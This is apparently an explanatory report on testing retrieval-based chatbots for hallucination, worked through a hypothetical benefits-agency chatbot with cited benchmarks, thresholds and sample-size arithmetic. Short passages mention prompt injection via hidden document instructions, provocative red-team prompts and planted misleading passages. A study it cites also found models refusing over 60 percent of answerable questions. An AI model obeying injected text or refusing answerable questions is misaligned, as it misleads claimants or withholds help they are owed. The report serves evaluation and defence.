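The basic instruction was to cite a fact or write "no citation". The conservative instruction was to rely strictly on the context and say "I don't know" if it held no clear answer. An opinion-based instruction presented the facts as somebody's beliefs and asked what that person would say, because earlier research had found that this framing keeps models closer to the text.

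The model received no documents, all the remaining facts, or five facts chosen by a retriever. The retriever either looked for facts similar to the question or used HyDE, in which a language model first drafts imaginary answers and the retriever looks for facts similar to those. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4o abstained, which would ideally be 100 percent.

| Instruction | No documents | All remaining facts | Five facts similar to the question | Five facts found with HyDE |
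|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.8% | 26.6% | 40.2% | 39.0% |
| Conservative | not applicable | 49.2% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| Opinion-based | not applicable | 32.0% | 38.4% | 39.3% |

The conservative instruction raised abstention by 20 to 23 points over the basic one. The model abstained less when given all the remaining facts than when given five, perhaps because a longer text contains more passages that look like answers but aren't. The two retrievers performed about equally, given a margin of error of about 5 points either way with 331 questions.

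In the best case, the model still answered 39.3 percent of the questions, and 33.1 percent of those answers were at least partly correct. About 26 percent of all questions therefore got a mostly wrong answer, compared with about 75 percent under the basic instruction and no documents. Retrieval and a stricter instruction together prevented roughly two thirds of the errors, but a public agency could hardly accept the rest. The grading was suitably strict for such an agency, because an answer that left out a hard deadline or an eligibility condition counted as mostly wrong.

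In the same best case, abstention varied widely around the average, from 51 percent on pensions to 84 percent on driver education. Foo and colleagues suggest that a subject's complexity and specialisation affect abstention, but they tested only one subject for each combination of the two, so they cannot separate these effects from other differences between the subjects. The health insurance figure of 69 percent is based on 29 questions and could be off by 17 points. An operator therefore cannot assume that a figure from a similar subject applies to its own.

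GPT-4o is now an old model. GovTech, the Singapore government technology agency where Foo and colleagues developed the test, has since put the same 331 questions to newer models with the conservative instruction. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, last run in August 2026, reports an average score of 58 percent, with the listed models ranging from 24 to 70 percent. These scores are not comparable with the 60.7 percent above. An earlier edition, GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark*, explains that the score combines how often a model abstains with how accurate its answers are when it does not. The results suggest that the problem persists in newer models, but a combined score does not show how often each one abstained.

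Do Rosario and colleagues reported abstention separately for finished products. They collected one web page for each of their 1,000 questions and found that 18 pages lacked the answer. They kept those 18 questions as "canaries", which a system should decline to answer because its documents do not cover them. They asked each product every canary three times, for 54 trials per product.

| Product | Canary trials answered | Of those, factually correct | Abstention on all questions | Accuracy when answering |
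|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 12 of 54 | 6 | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini RAG | 53 of 54 | 33 | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 9 of 54 | 6 | 11.1% | 97.5% |

A buyer who compared accuracy alone would see almost no difference between the products. An ordinary accuracy score would also have counted 45 of the 74 canary answers as correct, because they happened to be true. However, CustomGPT.ai's caution also led it to decline about 10 percent of the questions that its documents did answer, judging by its overall abstention rate, against about 2 percent for OpenAI's product.

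All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product they were testing. They released their records for others to check, and they disclose that the two rival products received an explicit instruction to decline while their own did not, which should have favoured the rivals. With only 18 canaries, the gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI could be chance, but the gap between either of them and the Gemini product could not. The Gemini product ran on one of Google's smaller models with minimal reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how Google's best models would perform.

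*Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026), an audit of a service built on World Bank documents, argues that nobody can tell from the model card alone whether such a service is safe. IMDA suggests that developers test the whole service by adapting KnowOrNot to their own knowledge base and retriever.

### Altering a fact

Leave-one-out shows only what the chatbot does when the documents don't contain the answer. To test whether it follows the documents or the model's memory when the two disagree, as they will after every change of policy, the operator alters an entry.

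The operator starts with a rule that the model has memorised, according to the baseline. It changes the savings limit in a test copy of the knowledge base from 16,000 euros to, for example, 13,750, and asks the chatbot what the limit is. If the chatbot answers 13,750, it followed the entry; if it answers 16,000, it used its memory. The new figure should be one that was never in force, because the model might have memorised an old limit. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using fictional people and organisations, which no model can have memorised.

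The operator also has to rewrite the whole entry consistently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) offers an explanation for why two earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other about whether models follow altered text. Models kept to their memory about 47 percent of the time in a 2021 experiment, but followed the altered text about 96 percent of the time in a 2024 experiment. The 2021 researchers had swapped only the key names, leaving details that still fitted the original answer, while the 2024 researchers had used fluent new passages.

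Fouilhé and colleagues similarly found that a coherent passage of about 120 tokens influenced all 31 of their models more than a one-line false statement did. If the operator changes the savings limit but leaves a worked example based on 16,000 euros, the test partly measures how the model handles an inconsistent entry.

Foo and colleagues object that altered documents, like those in the 2024 benchmark ClashEval, are unrealistic. ClashEval deliberately changes passages to contradict known facts. They argue that in actual use, the retrieved text is more often close to the subject but insufficient. That is a good reason to run leave-one-out as well. But at the benefits agency, entries routinely contradict the model's memory, because this happens whenever a limit changes after the model's training ended.

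Jeripity Venkata tested how five models handle such contradictions, using 450 questions about facts such as who directed a particular film. Each question was paired with a sentence that gave a false answer. In some trials, the sentence came before the question. In others, the model answered first and saw the sentence in the next turn. In a further experiment on 100 of the questions, the model was told to use only the document or only its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

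| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instruction had the largest effect, which is encouraging for an operator that writes its own instructions. The drop after a previous answer is a concern for any chatbot that holds conversations. If the benefits chatbot states the old savings limit and the retriever finds the new entry only at the next question, the chatbot may repeat the old limit. An operator will miss this problem if it tests every question in a fresh conversation.

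GPT-5.5 also relied on its memory more when the subject was well known. After giving its own answer, it followed the false sentence 71 percent of the time on the best-known subjects, compared with 95 percent on the least-known. In closed-book tests, where models answer without documents, they tend to invent answers about obscure facts. So the appeals office's opening hours are a good test for invented answers, and the headline rate of the main housing benefit is a good test for stale memory.

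The perfect scores in the fourth column seem to conflict with the 31-point loss that Sun and colleagues found in GPT-5.2, but the tasks were different. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from one sentence, while Sun and colleagues used longer passages that often required paraphrase or inference. Their loss was largest with absurd content, and they too found that contradictions did little harm when a model only had to copy a sentence. A claimant's question about what applies to her circumstances is closer to the tasks Sun and colleagues used, so the operator should alter entries that the chatbot has to apply as well as ones it can repeat. Jeripity Venkata also cautions that results from artificial contradictions do not reliably carry over to real RAG systems.

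Sun and colleagues tried ways to make models rely more on a passage. Repeating the passage worked about as well as adding an explanation of why it differed from the model's belief, and sometimes better. They also gave models two conflicting passages at once and expected them to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored only 59.7 out of 100 when the conflict was plausible. An agency creates such a conflict when it adds a new entry without deleting the old one.

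Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 openly available models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Small changes in the question's wording shifted one model's reliance on memory by 80 points or more. Training after pretraining cut memory-based answers by about 13 points in Alibaba's Qwen3 family but raised them by about 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Mistral's Ministral 3.

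Many of these models were old or small, and nobody had told them to trust the text, so a chatbot with conservative instructions should answer more consistently. The operator should still ask each altered question in several ways, and cannot assume that a new model version will behave like the last one.

### Finding the part that failed

A bad answer in a test can come from a retrieval failure, in which the retriever did not find the right entry, or a generation failure, in which the model had the right entry but did not use it properly. To know which to repair, the operator can check the log of retrieved entries. The operator can then confirm the diagnosis by giving the model the right entry directly and asking again. If the answer is now correct, the retriever was at fault.

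Precision and recall measure each component. Precision is the share of a component's output that belongs there, and recall is the share of what belongs there that the component produced. IMDA uses both terms for retrieval and calls the corresponding measures for an answer's text grounding and completeness.

| Part | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Share of retrieved entries that are relevant | Share of relevant entries that the retriever found |
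| Answer | Groundedness: share of the answer's claims that the documents support | Completeness: share of the important facts in the documents that the answer includes |

To measure groundedness, the operator saves each answer with the entries retrieved for it. A grader model splits the answer into claims and checks each one against those entries. For very short answers, a single yes or no for the whole answer is enough.

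The claimant who must report a pay rise might need two entries, one that sets the 14-day deadline and another that says he must use an online form. The retriever returns five entries, including the deadline but not the form. Its precision is 1 in 5, or 20 percent, and its recall is 1 in 2, or 50 percent. The chatbot again gives the deadline and invents the exemption for students, so groundedness is 50 percent, as before. Completeness is 100 percent, because the answer includes the one relevant fact that the model received. The operator can conclude that the answer omits the form because the retriever didn't find it, and that the model made up the exemption.

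IMDA advises operators to improve the retriever's recall first, because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages but cannot use an entry they never received. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, the model may be getting too much irrelevant text. Operators can also use the questions from a leave-one-out test to measure recall, by restoring all the entries and checking whether the retriever finds the one each question is based on.

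An operator can also use the log to see why the system refused to answer. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that in a third of their own product's failures, it abstained even though the retrieved text contained the answer. Without the log, the operator couldn't tell these failures from cases where the retriever found nothing, and might waste weeks improving a retriever that worked.

An answer that repeats the wrong entry is fully grounded, so it can get a high groundedness score and still be incorrect. A grader model's own knowledge can also distort its judgement of whether a text supports a claim.

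### When the documents are flawed

The documents in the tests so far have been clear, even when the tester made them false, but real knowledge bases contain gaps, contradictions and vague wording. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used language models to introduce six kinds of defect into answerable questions and their passages, following 176 written recipes. Each defect had a mild version, which a competent model should still answer, and two stronger versions, which it should refuse to answer. Several models had to approve each item unanimously, which left 1,600 questions with a single document and 1,506 with several.

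For each defect, the table gives an invented benefits example and the average share of cases in which the tested models answered when they should have refused.

| Defect | Example | Answered anyway, one document | Answered anyway, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The allowance" could mean either of two benefits | 50% | 32% |
| Contradiction | Two entries give different deadlines | 12% | 44% |
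| Missing information | The entry refers to a limit but does not state it | 12% | 57% |
| False premise | The claimant asks about a student exemption that the entry rules out | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong level of detail | The claimant asks for the average payment in her city, and the entry gives two sample payments | 6% | 53% |
| Opinion or prediction | The claimant asks whether the rule is fair | 10% | 33% |

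The figures for several documents are more relevant to RAG, which usually supplies more than one passage. They suggest that a model can easily miss a contradiction or a gap when it has other text to work with.

Muhamed and colleagues' headline measure is stricter than the one in the table, because a model had to refuse and name the right defect. The best score on that measure was 73.0 percent with one document and 47.4 percent with several. Any refusal protects a claimant, whatever reason the chatbot gives. The reason matters more to the agency's staff, who need to know whether to add an entry or reconcile two that conflict.

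There was a trade-off between caution and usefulness. GPT-4o answered only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused when given one document, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it should have answered. Larger models were not consistently better, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 more time to reason improved its refusals by less than a point. Training models on preferred and rejected responses helped. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date, but an operator can still use the six defects as a checklist for its own test questions.

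The benchmark has no category for a document that is clear, complete and wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) edited a passage to support a wrong answer and placed it among other retrieved passages. Small models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6 percent of the questions despite an explicit instruction to abstain where necessary. They repeated the planted error in 63 percent of those answers, or on about 26 percent of the misleading questions. Setiawan points out that such an instruction makes a model check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

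### Should the model always follow the documents?

Whether repeating a planted error counts as a failure depends on what the operator wants. Setiawan treats it as a failure, but the benefits agency promised to answer only from current entries, so its chatbot should repeat the error.

The case for strict adherence to the documents is that the agency can inspect and correct an entry but cannot see or edit the model's memory.

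The argument against making a chatbot answer strictly from its documents is that it will repeat every mistake in them. Jeripity Venkata notes that a model's readiness to follow text makes it correctable but also vulnerable to fluent misinformation, and suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that this works against a determined attacker. Sun and colleagues warn that following the context blindly increases the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, but they also warn against relying on memory alone.

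The disagreement is largely about who vouches for the documents. Anyone could have written the pages an assistant finds on the open web, so some resistance to them is sensible. The benefits agency's staff, however, write and edit all 300 entries. If an entry contradicts the model's memory, a recent rule change is a more likely explanation than a staff error.

Staff do make errors, though. If someone types 1,600 euros instead of 16,000, a model that checks entries against its memory might catch the mistake, but it would also flag a real cut in the limit to 12,000, because both figures contradict its memory. The agency can avoid this problem and still catch errors by running the check when staff edit an entry, rather than in the chatbot. A model can compare the new text with the old text and its own knowledge, and flag any surprising figure for a person to confirm. The chatbot that talks to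 claimants then follows the approved entry.

### A leave-one-out test of the benefits chatbot

The operator can reuse the 300 questions from the baseline after checking for answers that appear in more than one place. For example, the entry on couples might restate the savings limit for single people. Removing the main entry would then leave the answer in the documents, and the chatbot would be right to give it. Suppose the operator drops 40 questions for this reason and keeps 260.

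For each remaining question, the operator removes the entry containing the answer from a test copy of the knowledge base, updates the search index, and asks the question in a new conversation using the chatbot's real instructions. The operator records the response and the entries retrieved, then restores the entry. Suppose the chatbot abstains 221 times and answers 39 times, a failure rate of 15 percent.

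The 39 answers need sorting by cause. Say 24 match the removed entry. Those almost certainly came from the model's memory. Another nine give a figure from a neighbouring entry, such as the savings limit for childcare benefit instead of the one for housing benefit. These are misreadings of the documents, and clearer entry titles might prevent them. The last six give figures that appear in no entry, so they are either old rules from the model's memory or inventions. The no-documents baseline can help separate the two, because a figure that the model gives consistently under several wordings of the question is more likely to be a memory.

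A chatbot that declined every question would pass this test, so the operator asks the same 260 questions again with every entry in place. Suppose the chatbot now declines 20 of them, and the log shows that the retriever missed the right entry in 14 cases. For those 14, the retriever needs work. In the other six, the model received the right entry but still declined to answer, so its instructions may be too strict.

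Even if the chatbot abstained on all 260 questions with the entries removed, it could still answer from memory on a little over 1 percent of similar questions, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Real claimants also phrase their questions less neatly than a tester who has the entry open, so the operator should add wordings from actual enquiries.

The chatbot answered from memory on the 24 rules when their entries were missing, but it might not do so when the entries are present. To find out, the operator can restore those entries with altered figures and ask again, both in new conversations and after the chatbot has already stated the old figure. If it still gives the old figure for a rule, it may get that rule wrong the next time the agency changes it.

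## What does a test programme look like, from choosing risks to retesting after an update?

In the leave-one-out example, the benefits chatbot answered 15 percent of the questions whose entries the operator had removed. To decide whether to launch, the operator needs more than that figure. It needs a limit chosen before it saw the result, enough questions to trust the result, and a named person who can refuse the launch. It also needs a plan for repeating the tests, because the model, the instructions and the 300 policy entries will all change.

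IMDA's Starter Kit describes a test programme in three steps. First, an organisation identifies the risks that matter for its application and sets a threshold for each. Second, it runs the tests. Third, it analyses the results and decides whether to launch, make repairs or test again. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, and on comments from over 60 companies. The advice is therefore based on what practitioners have found workable, not on a controlled comparison of tested and untested services.

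### Choosing what to test

IMDA lists five common risks: hallucination, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts that trick an application into ignoring its safeguards. Few organisations can test all five thoroughly. IMDA suggests listing the ways people will use the application, identifying the risks in each, and rating those risks by severity and likelihood. A risk is more severe when errors affect people's health or life chances or when the users are vulnerable, and more likely when nobody reviews the answers or when users can type whatever they like.

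CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, ranked hallucination as its top risk because one wrong figure could discredit a whole report. It also worried that someone might manipulate the system into producing a "zero-emission" result, or that customers' data might leak.

Claimants will ask the benefits chatbot what they can get, what they must report and how to appeal. A wrong answer can cost them money, and nobody checks the answers before claimants read them, so hallucination is a severe and likely risk. Data leakage matters less if the chatbot has no access to claim files, though IMDA recommends a simple check even for minor risks.

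Tests for hallucination need both in-domain and out-of-domain questions. The chatbot should answer in-domain questions accurately and decline the rest. In IMDA's example, a shop's chatbot explains the refund policy for a television but declines to say whether parents should answer for their children's crimes. Questions just outside the domain are more revealing, such as asking a flight-booking service to reserve a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket, or asking a benefits chatbot how the tax office will treat a claimant's payments. If the chatbot always declines with the same sentence, the operator can check for it automatically.

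IMDA recommends that subject experts help write the test questions, which should cover common enquiries, high-stakes ones, spelling mistakes and different kinds of user. For instance, a test of Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigators used 200 cases in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults such as missing values. Because fixed questions cover only the risks that somebody has thought of, IMDA pairs them with red teaming, in which testers probe freely for failures, often over a long conversation.

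The operator starts with output tests, because claimants see only the output. If the answers are poor, it can then test each component alone or run the chatbot with and without it. For example, if a new filter that blocks weakly matching entries increases refusals without reducing errors, the operator can remove it.

### Setting thresholds before testing

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, because a team that chooses its pass mark after seeing the score can always choose one that the system meets. IMDA allows an organisation to change a threshold later if it documents the evidence for the change. The organisation might tighten the threshold if the remaining failures are worse than expected, or loosen it if another safeguard limits the harm. This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse when a launch date is close, so any looser threshold should be approved by someone who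 isn't responsible for meeting that date.

IMDA reserves absolute thresholds, which it calls "hard gates", for severe or irreversible harms and for limits set by regulation. For illegal content and dangerous answers about self-harm, it recommends a threshold of zero failures in the test, but acknowledges that the application may still fail in rare cases after launch.

If no absolute limit exists, an organisation can compare the application with something else. The table applies IMDA's four main comparisons to the benefits chatbot.

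| Compared with | Possible threshold | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | At least as accurate as the agency's telephone staff | Staff can also notice that a caller is confused, which an accuracy score misses |
| Similar services | As accurate as other agencies' chatbots | Comparable results are scarce |
| The base model | No less safe than the model without the operator's additions | The bare model has never seen the agency's current entries |
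| The previous version | No worse than the chatbot now in use | The previous version may have been poor |

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sends a chatbot 1,600 prompts that try to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate replies. Its default threshold is 95 percent safe responses, on the grounds that most users are benign and no application can resist every ingenious attack. A chatbot could meet this threshold with 80 unsafe replies, but because the prompts are deliberately provocative, this does not mean that 5 percent of ordinary conversations would go wrong. Even a single failure that could mislead citizens or give harmful specialised advice requires investigation, whatever the overall score. Litmus tests mainly for unsafe replies, so the benefits agency would still need its own accuracy tests.

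A case study by Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, shows a release gate at work on a company's internal marketing assistant. The gate runs whenever developers merge new code, and it checks five measures:

- The assistant completes at least 80 percent of tasks.
- It keeps track of the context in at least 90 percent of research conversations.
- It passes at least 95 percent of safety tests.
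- It cites evidence in at least 80 percent of answers that need retrieval.
- It responds within 15 seconds at least 95 percent of the time.

A version that meets all five thresholds can go ahead. If any measure falls below 70 percent of its threshold, the gate rejects the version. Engineers decide what to do with versions in between.

Over 38 test runs, the gate rejected two versions, both because they had largely stopped citing evidence. Without the citation measure, both would have passed. An operator that tests only task completion and safety could miss a failure that matters for hallucination. These results cover only one system and two bad versions, and the measure checks only whether an answer cites evidence, not whether the evidence supports it.

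Some of the thresholds were also loose. The rejection line for safety was 66.5 percent, so a version that failed 30 percent of its safety tests would have gone to the engineers instead of being rejected outright. The assistant normally cited evidence 88 to 95 percent of the time, so it could have become noticeably worse and still met the 80 percent threshold. Also comparing each version with the previous one would catch such a decline.

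### How many questions are enough?

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are enough to find common faults but not to rule out rare ones.

Suppose the chatbot makes no mistakes on n independent questions. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

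p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot answers 300 questions without a mistake, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a chatbot that fails on one question in 100 would still get all 300 right about one time in 20. The limit is 5.8 percent after 50 correct answers in a row and 1.5 percent after 200.

IMDA appears to have made an error in its example of this arithmetic. It says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but the formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

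When a test does produce failures, the margin of error for a pass rate r is approximately:

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

A pass rate of 95 percent on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 95 percent will therefore meet a 95 percent threshold only about half the time, and a slightly worse one will often pass by chance. An agency that wants to be confident of a true rate of at least 95 percent should set a higher threshold, which on a 300-question test means at least 293 right answers, or 97.7 percent.

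Comparing two versions takes many more questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each version needs about this many:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 4 percent takes about 1,140 questions per version. An operator that tests each version on only 200 could easily miss it.

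Asking both versions the same questions makes it easier to tell a real change from chance. Suppose the old version fails 6 of 300 questions and the new one fails 12. If these were separate sets of questions, the gap could easily be due to chance. But if the new version fails the same six questions and six more, all six changes are for the worse. Six changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time.

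A model may also answer the same question differently each time. IMDA advises repeating tests and looking at the average, best and worst results. Three runs of 300 questions give 900 answers, but a chatbot that gets a rule wrong once will probably get it wrong again. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8, the 900 answers are equivalent to only about 900/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or 346, independent answers. New questions therefore improve the estimate more than extra runs. Repeated runs still help find questions the chatbot answers inconsistently.

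None of these formulas corrects for unrealistic test questions. If the operator writes 1,000 tidy questions but claimants send hurried, misspelled ones, the error rate in real use could fall outside even a narrow margin of error.

### Learning from the failures

IMDA points out that an application with an overall accuracy of 99 percent may be dangerous if the remaining 1 percent of answers could do serious harm. It recommends breaking results down by topic and reading the failures individually. Topic scores based on few questions are imprecise, however. If 200 questions cover ten topics equally, each topic has 20 questions, and 19 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76 to 99 percent. A poor topic score is a reason to look closer, partly because the grader model sometimes marks a correct answer as wrong.

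GPT-Legal shows how testers can combine several measures and use the results to fix a tool. The Singapore Academy of Law and IMDA built it to answer questions about Singapore's law and summarise court judgments. To test the summaries, they measured how many words and phrases matched a reference summary, which showed whether the tool used proper legal terms. They also checked whether the judgment supported each sentence of the summary, even where the wording differed. Human evaluators then looked for subtle errors that the automatic measures might miss.

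In response to the findings, the team changed GPT-Legal to highlight summary paragraphs with weak support in the judgment, flag names that appear in the summary but not in the source, and link the summary to matching passages so that readers can check it. These features leave some of the checking to the reader, which is reasonable for a lawyer who has the judgment. A benefits claimant is less able to judge a highlighted paragraph, so the agency should rely more on preventing errors and referring people to a caseworker. IMDA's account of the project gives no pass mark, so it is a better model for choosing measures than for deciding when to launch.

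### A release decision for the benefits chatbot

Suppose the agency and the operator agree on four tests in a dated document before anyone runs them. They draw ordinary and high-stakes questions at random from records of telephone enquiries, and agency staff write the answer key. In a large audit, telephone staff answered 90 percent of ordinary enquiries correctly. The agency wants the chatbot to do better, so it sets the threshold at 95 percent. If the chatbot scores 95 percent on 200 questions, its true accuracy is unlikely to be below about 91 percent.

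For questions about amounts, deadlines and appeal rights, the agency requires the chatbot to give no wrong answers. Declining to answer does not count as wrong in this test, but it counts against the chatbot in the test of ordinary enquiries.

The operator asks every question three times, each time in a new conversation. A high-stakes question fails if any of the three answers is wrong. For other questions, the operator averages the results.

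| Test | Questions | Threshold | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enquiries answered correctly | 200 | At least 95% | 95% | 96.5% |
| High-stakes enquiries answered wrongly | 300 | None | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-domain questions declined | 100 | At least 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Leave-one-out questions declined | 260 | At least 95% | 85% | 97% |

The first version is more accurate than the telephone staff on ordinary enquiries but cannot launch, because it fails two of the four tests. The retrieval log shows that three of the four wrong high-stakes answers came from the childcare benefit entry when the claimant had asked about housing benefit. In the fourth, the model received the right entry but invented an exemption. The operator gives the entries clearer titles, makes the instructions stricter, and adds a rule that sends the standard "I don't know" reply when no entry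 closely matches the enquiry.

The operator runs all four tests on the second version, including the two that the first version passed, because any of these repairs might have broken something else. It takes new questions from the telephone records and rewords the rest. If it reused the old questions, the score might improve only because the team had fixed the cases it had already seen.

This time the chatbot passes. Agency staff read every remaining failure and find omissions and needless refusals, but nothing likely to cost a claimant money. Three named people then sign. The operator's test lead confirms that the tests followed the plan, and the agency's head of policy confirms the answer key and the review of failures. The agency's director of benefits makes the decision and can refuse. This division follows the advice in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*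 (Zhou, 2026) to separate the roles of developers, independent testers and subject experts. The paper also recommends stating in advance which results block a release, because otherwise even good tests may have no effect.

Before she accepts the result, the director should know that even if the chatbot fails none of 300 high-stakes questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. If claimants ask 40,000 such questions a year, up to about 400 answers could be wrong. She could require 3,000 answers without a failure, which would lower the limit to 0.1 percent, or she could have the chatbot show the relevant entry beside every answer about money or deadlines. She could also launch in one district first.

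The written record should let someone who was not involved reconstruct the decision. It includes the model version, instructions, retriever settings and a copy of all the entries as they stood on the test date, along with the questions, retrieved entries, answers and grades. It also includes the thresholds, any later changes to them and the reasons for those changes, the director's conditions, and the signatures.

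### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, retriever and documents that produced it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) shows how much a seemingly harmless change can matter. Commey tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks: extracting data into a strict format, answering from documents with citations, and following instructions about format and refusals. He then added general-purpose rules to the user prompt or replaced the short system prompt with a fuller one. The table shows how many cases out of 30 passed every check.

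| Model and task | Original prompt | General rules added | Fuller system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, answers from documents | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama 3, data extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, answers from documents | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, following instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The rules that greatly improved Qwen's data extraction also made it worse at answering from documents, where its successes fell from 26 cases to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have adopted the rules with confidence. That drop is too large to be chance, but Llama 3's successes on documents varied between 16 and 22, which could be chance.

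Commey ran each case once, on small models, and wrote the prompts and tests himself. The document checks looked for citation markers and expected words, so an answer could fail without being false. The experiment is not a basis for predicting how a new prompt would affect a leading model, but it shows why the benefits operator should not assume a change is safe because it sounds sensible.

Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of important questions and past failures, and rerunning it after any change to the model, prompts or retrieval method, and after major changes to the documents. The team looks for newly broken rules and ignores harmless differences in wording. Bigger changes call for more testing. A new model might require the full set and fresh red teaming, while a small change to a prompt might need only part of the set, though Commey's results suggest caution about running only part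 of it after a prompt change.

IMDA adds scheduled reviews and user complaints as reasons to retest, and notes that the people using an application may change. The table applies these triggers to the benefits chatbot.

| Change | Example | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retires the current model | All tests, including the baseline without documents, because the new model remembers different things |
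| New instructions | The operator asks for friendlier answers | All fixed questions, including leave-one-out |
| New retriever settings | The model receives ten entries instead of five | Retrieval checks, then all fixed questions |
| One edited entry | The savings limit falls to 12,000 euros | Questions about that entry and related ones, in new and continuing conversations |
| Many new entries | The agency takes over disability benefits | All fixed questions, plus new ones for the new entries |
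| New user group | The agency offers the chatbot in another language | Existing questions as the new users would ask them |
| No known change | Three months have passed | A small sample of the fixed questions |

The last row matters because developers sometimes update a model without announcing it, as Commey points out. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing a model with a fixed version number, if the developer offers one.

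A more capable model does not always make a better service. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed teams that run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Some teams keep old models running alongside new ones because a newer model can break prompts and tests fitted to the old model's behaviour.

### Monitoring, incident logs and rollback

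After launch, staff can check a random sample of real answers, but this is a slow way to notice a decline. If they check 100 answers a week and the failure rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, they will see about four errors a week instead of two, which looks like ordinary variation. Detecting the change reliably would take about 11 weeks of checks before it and 11 after it. Retesting at the time of a known change is much faster.

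Large organisations can also pool what they learn from several services. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals do this by monitoring each LLM ability, such as summarising, across all the services that use it. Hospitals have traditionally monitored each predictive model separately because it was trained for one task, such as predicting sepsis, and became less accurate as the patient population changed. A general-purpose LLM has no single task, and hospitals use the same ability in many services.

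They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft consultation notes and write discharge instructions. Each service occasionally omits information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports of omissions from all three services, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then shortens the inputs for all three.

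The example is hypothetical, and Kellogg and colleagues present no trial of the method. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of abilities to monitor, and that very risky uses will probably still need their own checks. The idea adds little for an agency with a single chatbot, but it becomes useful if the same model also summarises claimants' letters for caseworkers, because a fault in one service would be a reason to test the other.

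Both kinds of monitoring depend on an incident log. When a claimant reports a wrong answer, the benefits agency should record the question, the answer, the entries retrieved, and the versions of the model, instructions and entries in use. It should then add the cause, the repair and the name of the person responsible. It should also add the failed question to the fixed test set, to catch the same fault if a later version brings it back. Logs can contain sensitive details about claimants, so Zhou also recommends testing that they mask or exclude such data.

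*75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by BSI, the British standards organisation. Three in four businesses in the study had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. The operator needs to keep that version ready to run and decide beforehand what will trigger the switch, such as one confirmed wrong deadline. The operator should be able to roll back the model, instructions or retriever without restoring old policy entries. Otherwise, an attempt to fix one false answer could bring back last year's savings limit.

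An earlier version may no longer be available if the developer has retired the model. The agency would then have to turn the chatbot off and send claimants to caseworkers, which works only if enough caseworkers still know the rules. Kellogg and colleagues raise the same problem in hospitals and suggest that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. Rollback also doesn't help claimants who have already acted on a wrong answer. The agency can contact them if they were signed in and the log links them to the answers they received.

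### How many organisations test in this way?

Limited survey evidence suggests that most organisations do some testing, often informally, but the figures don't show how many set a threshold for hallucination before launch.

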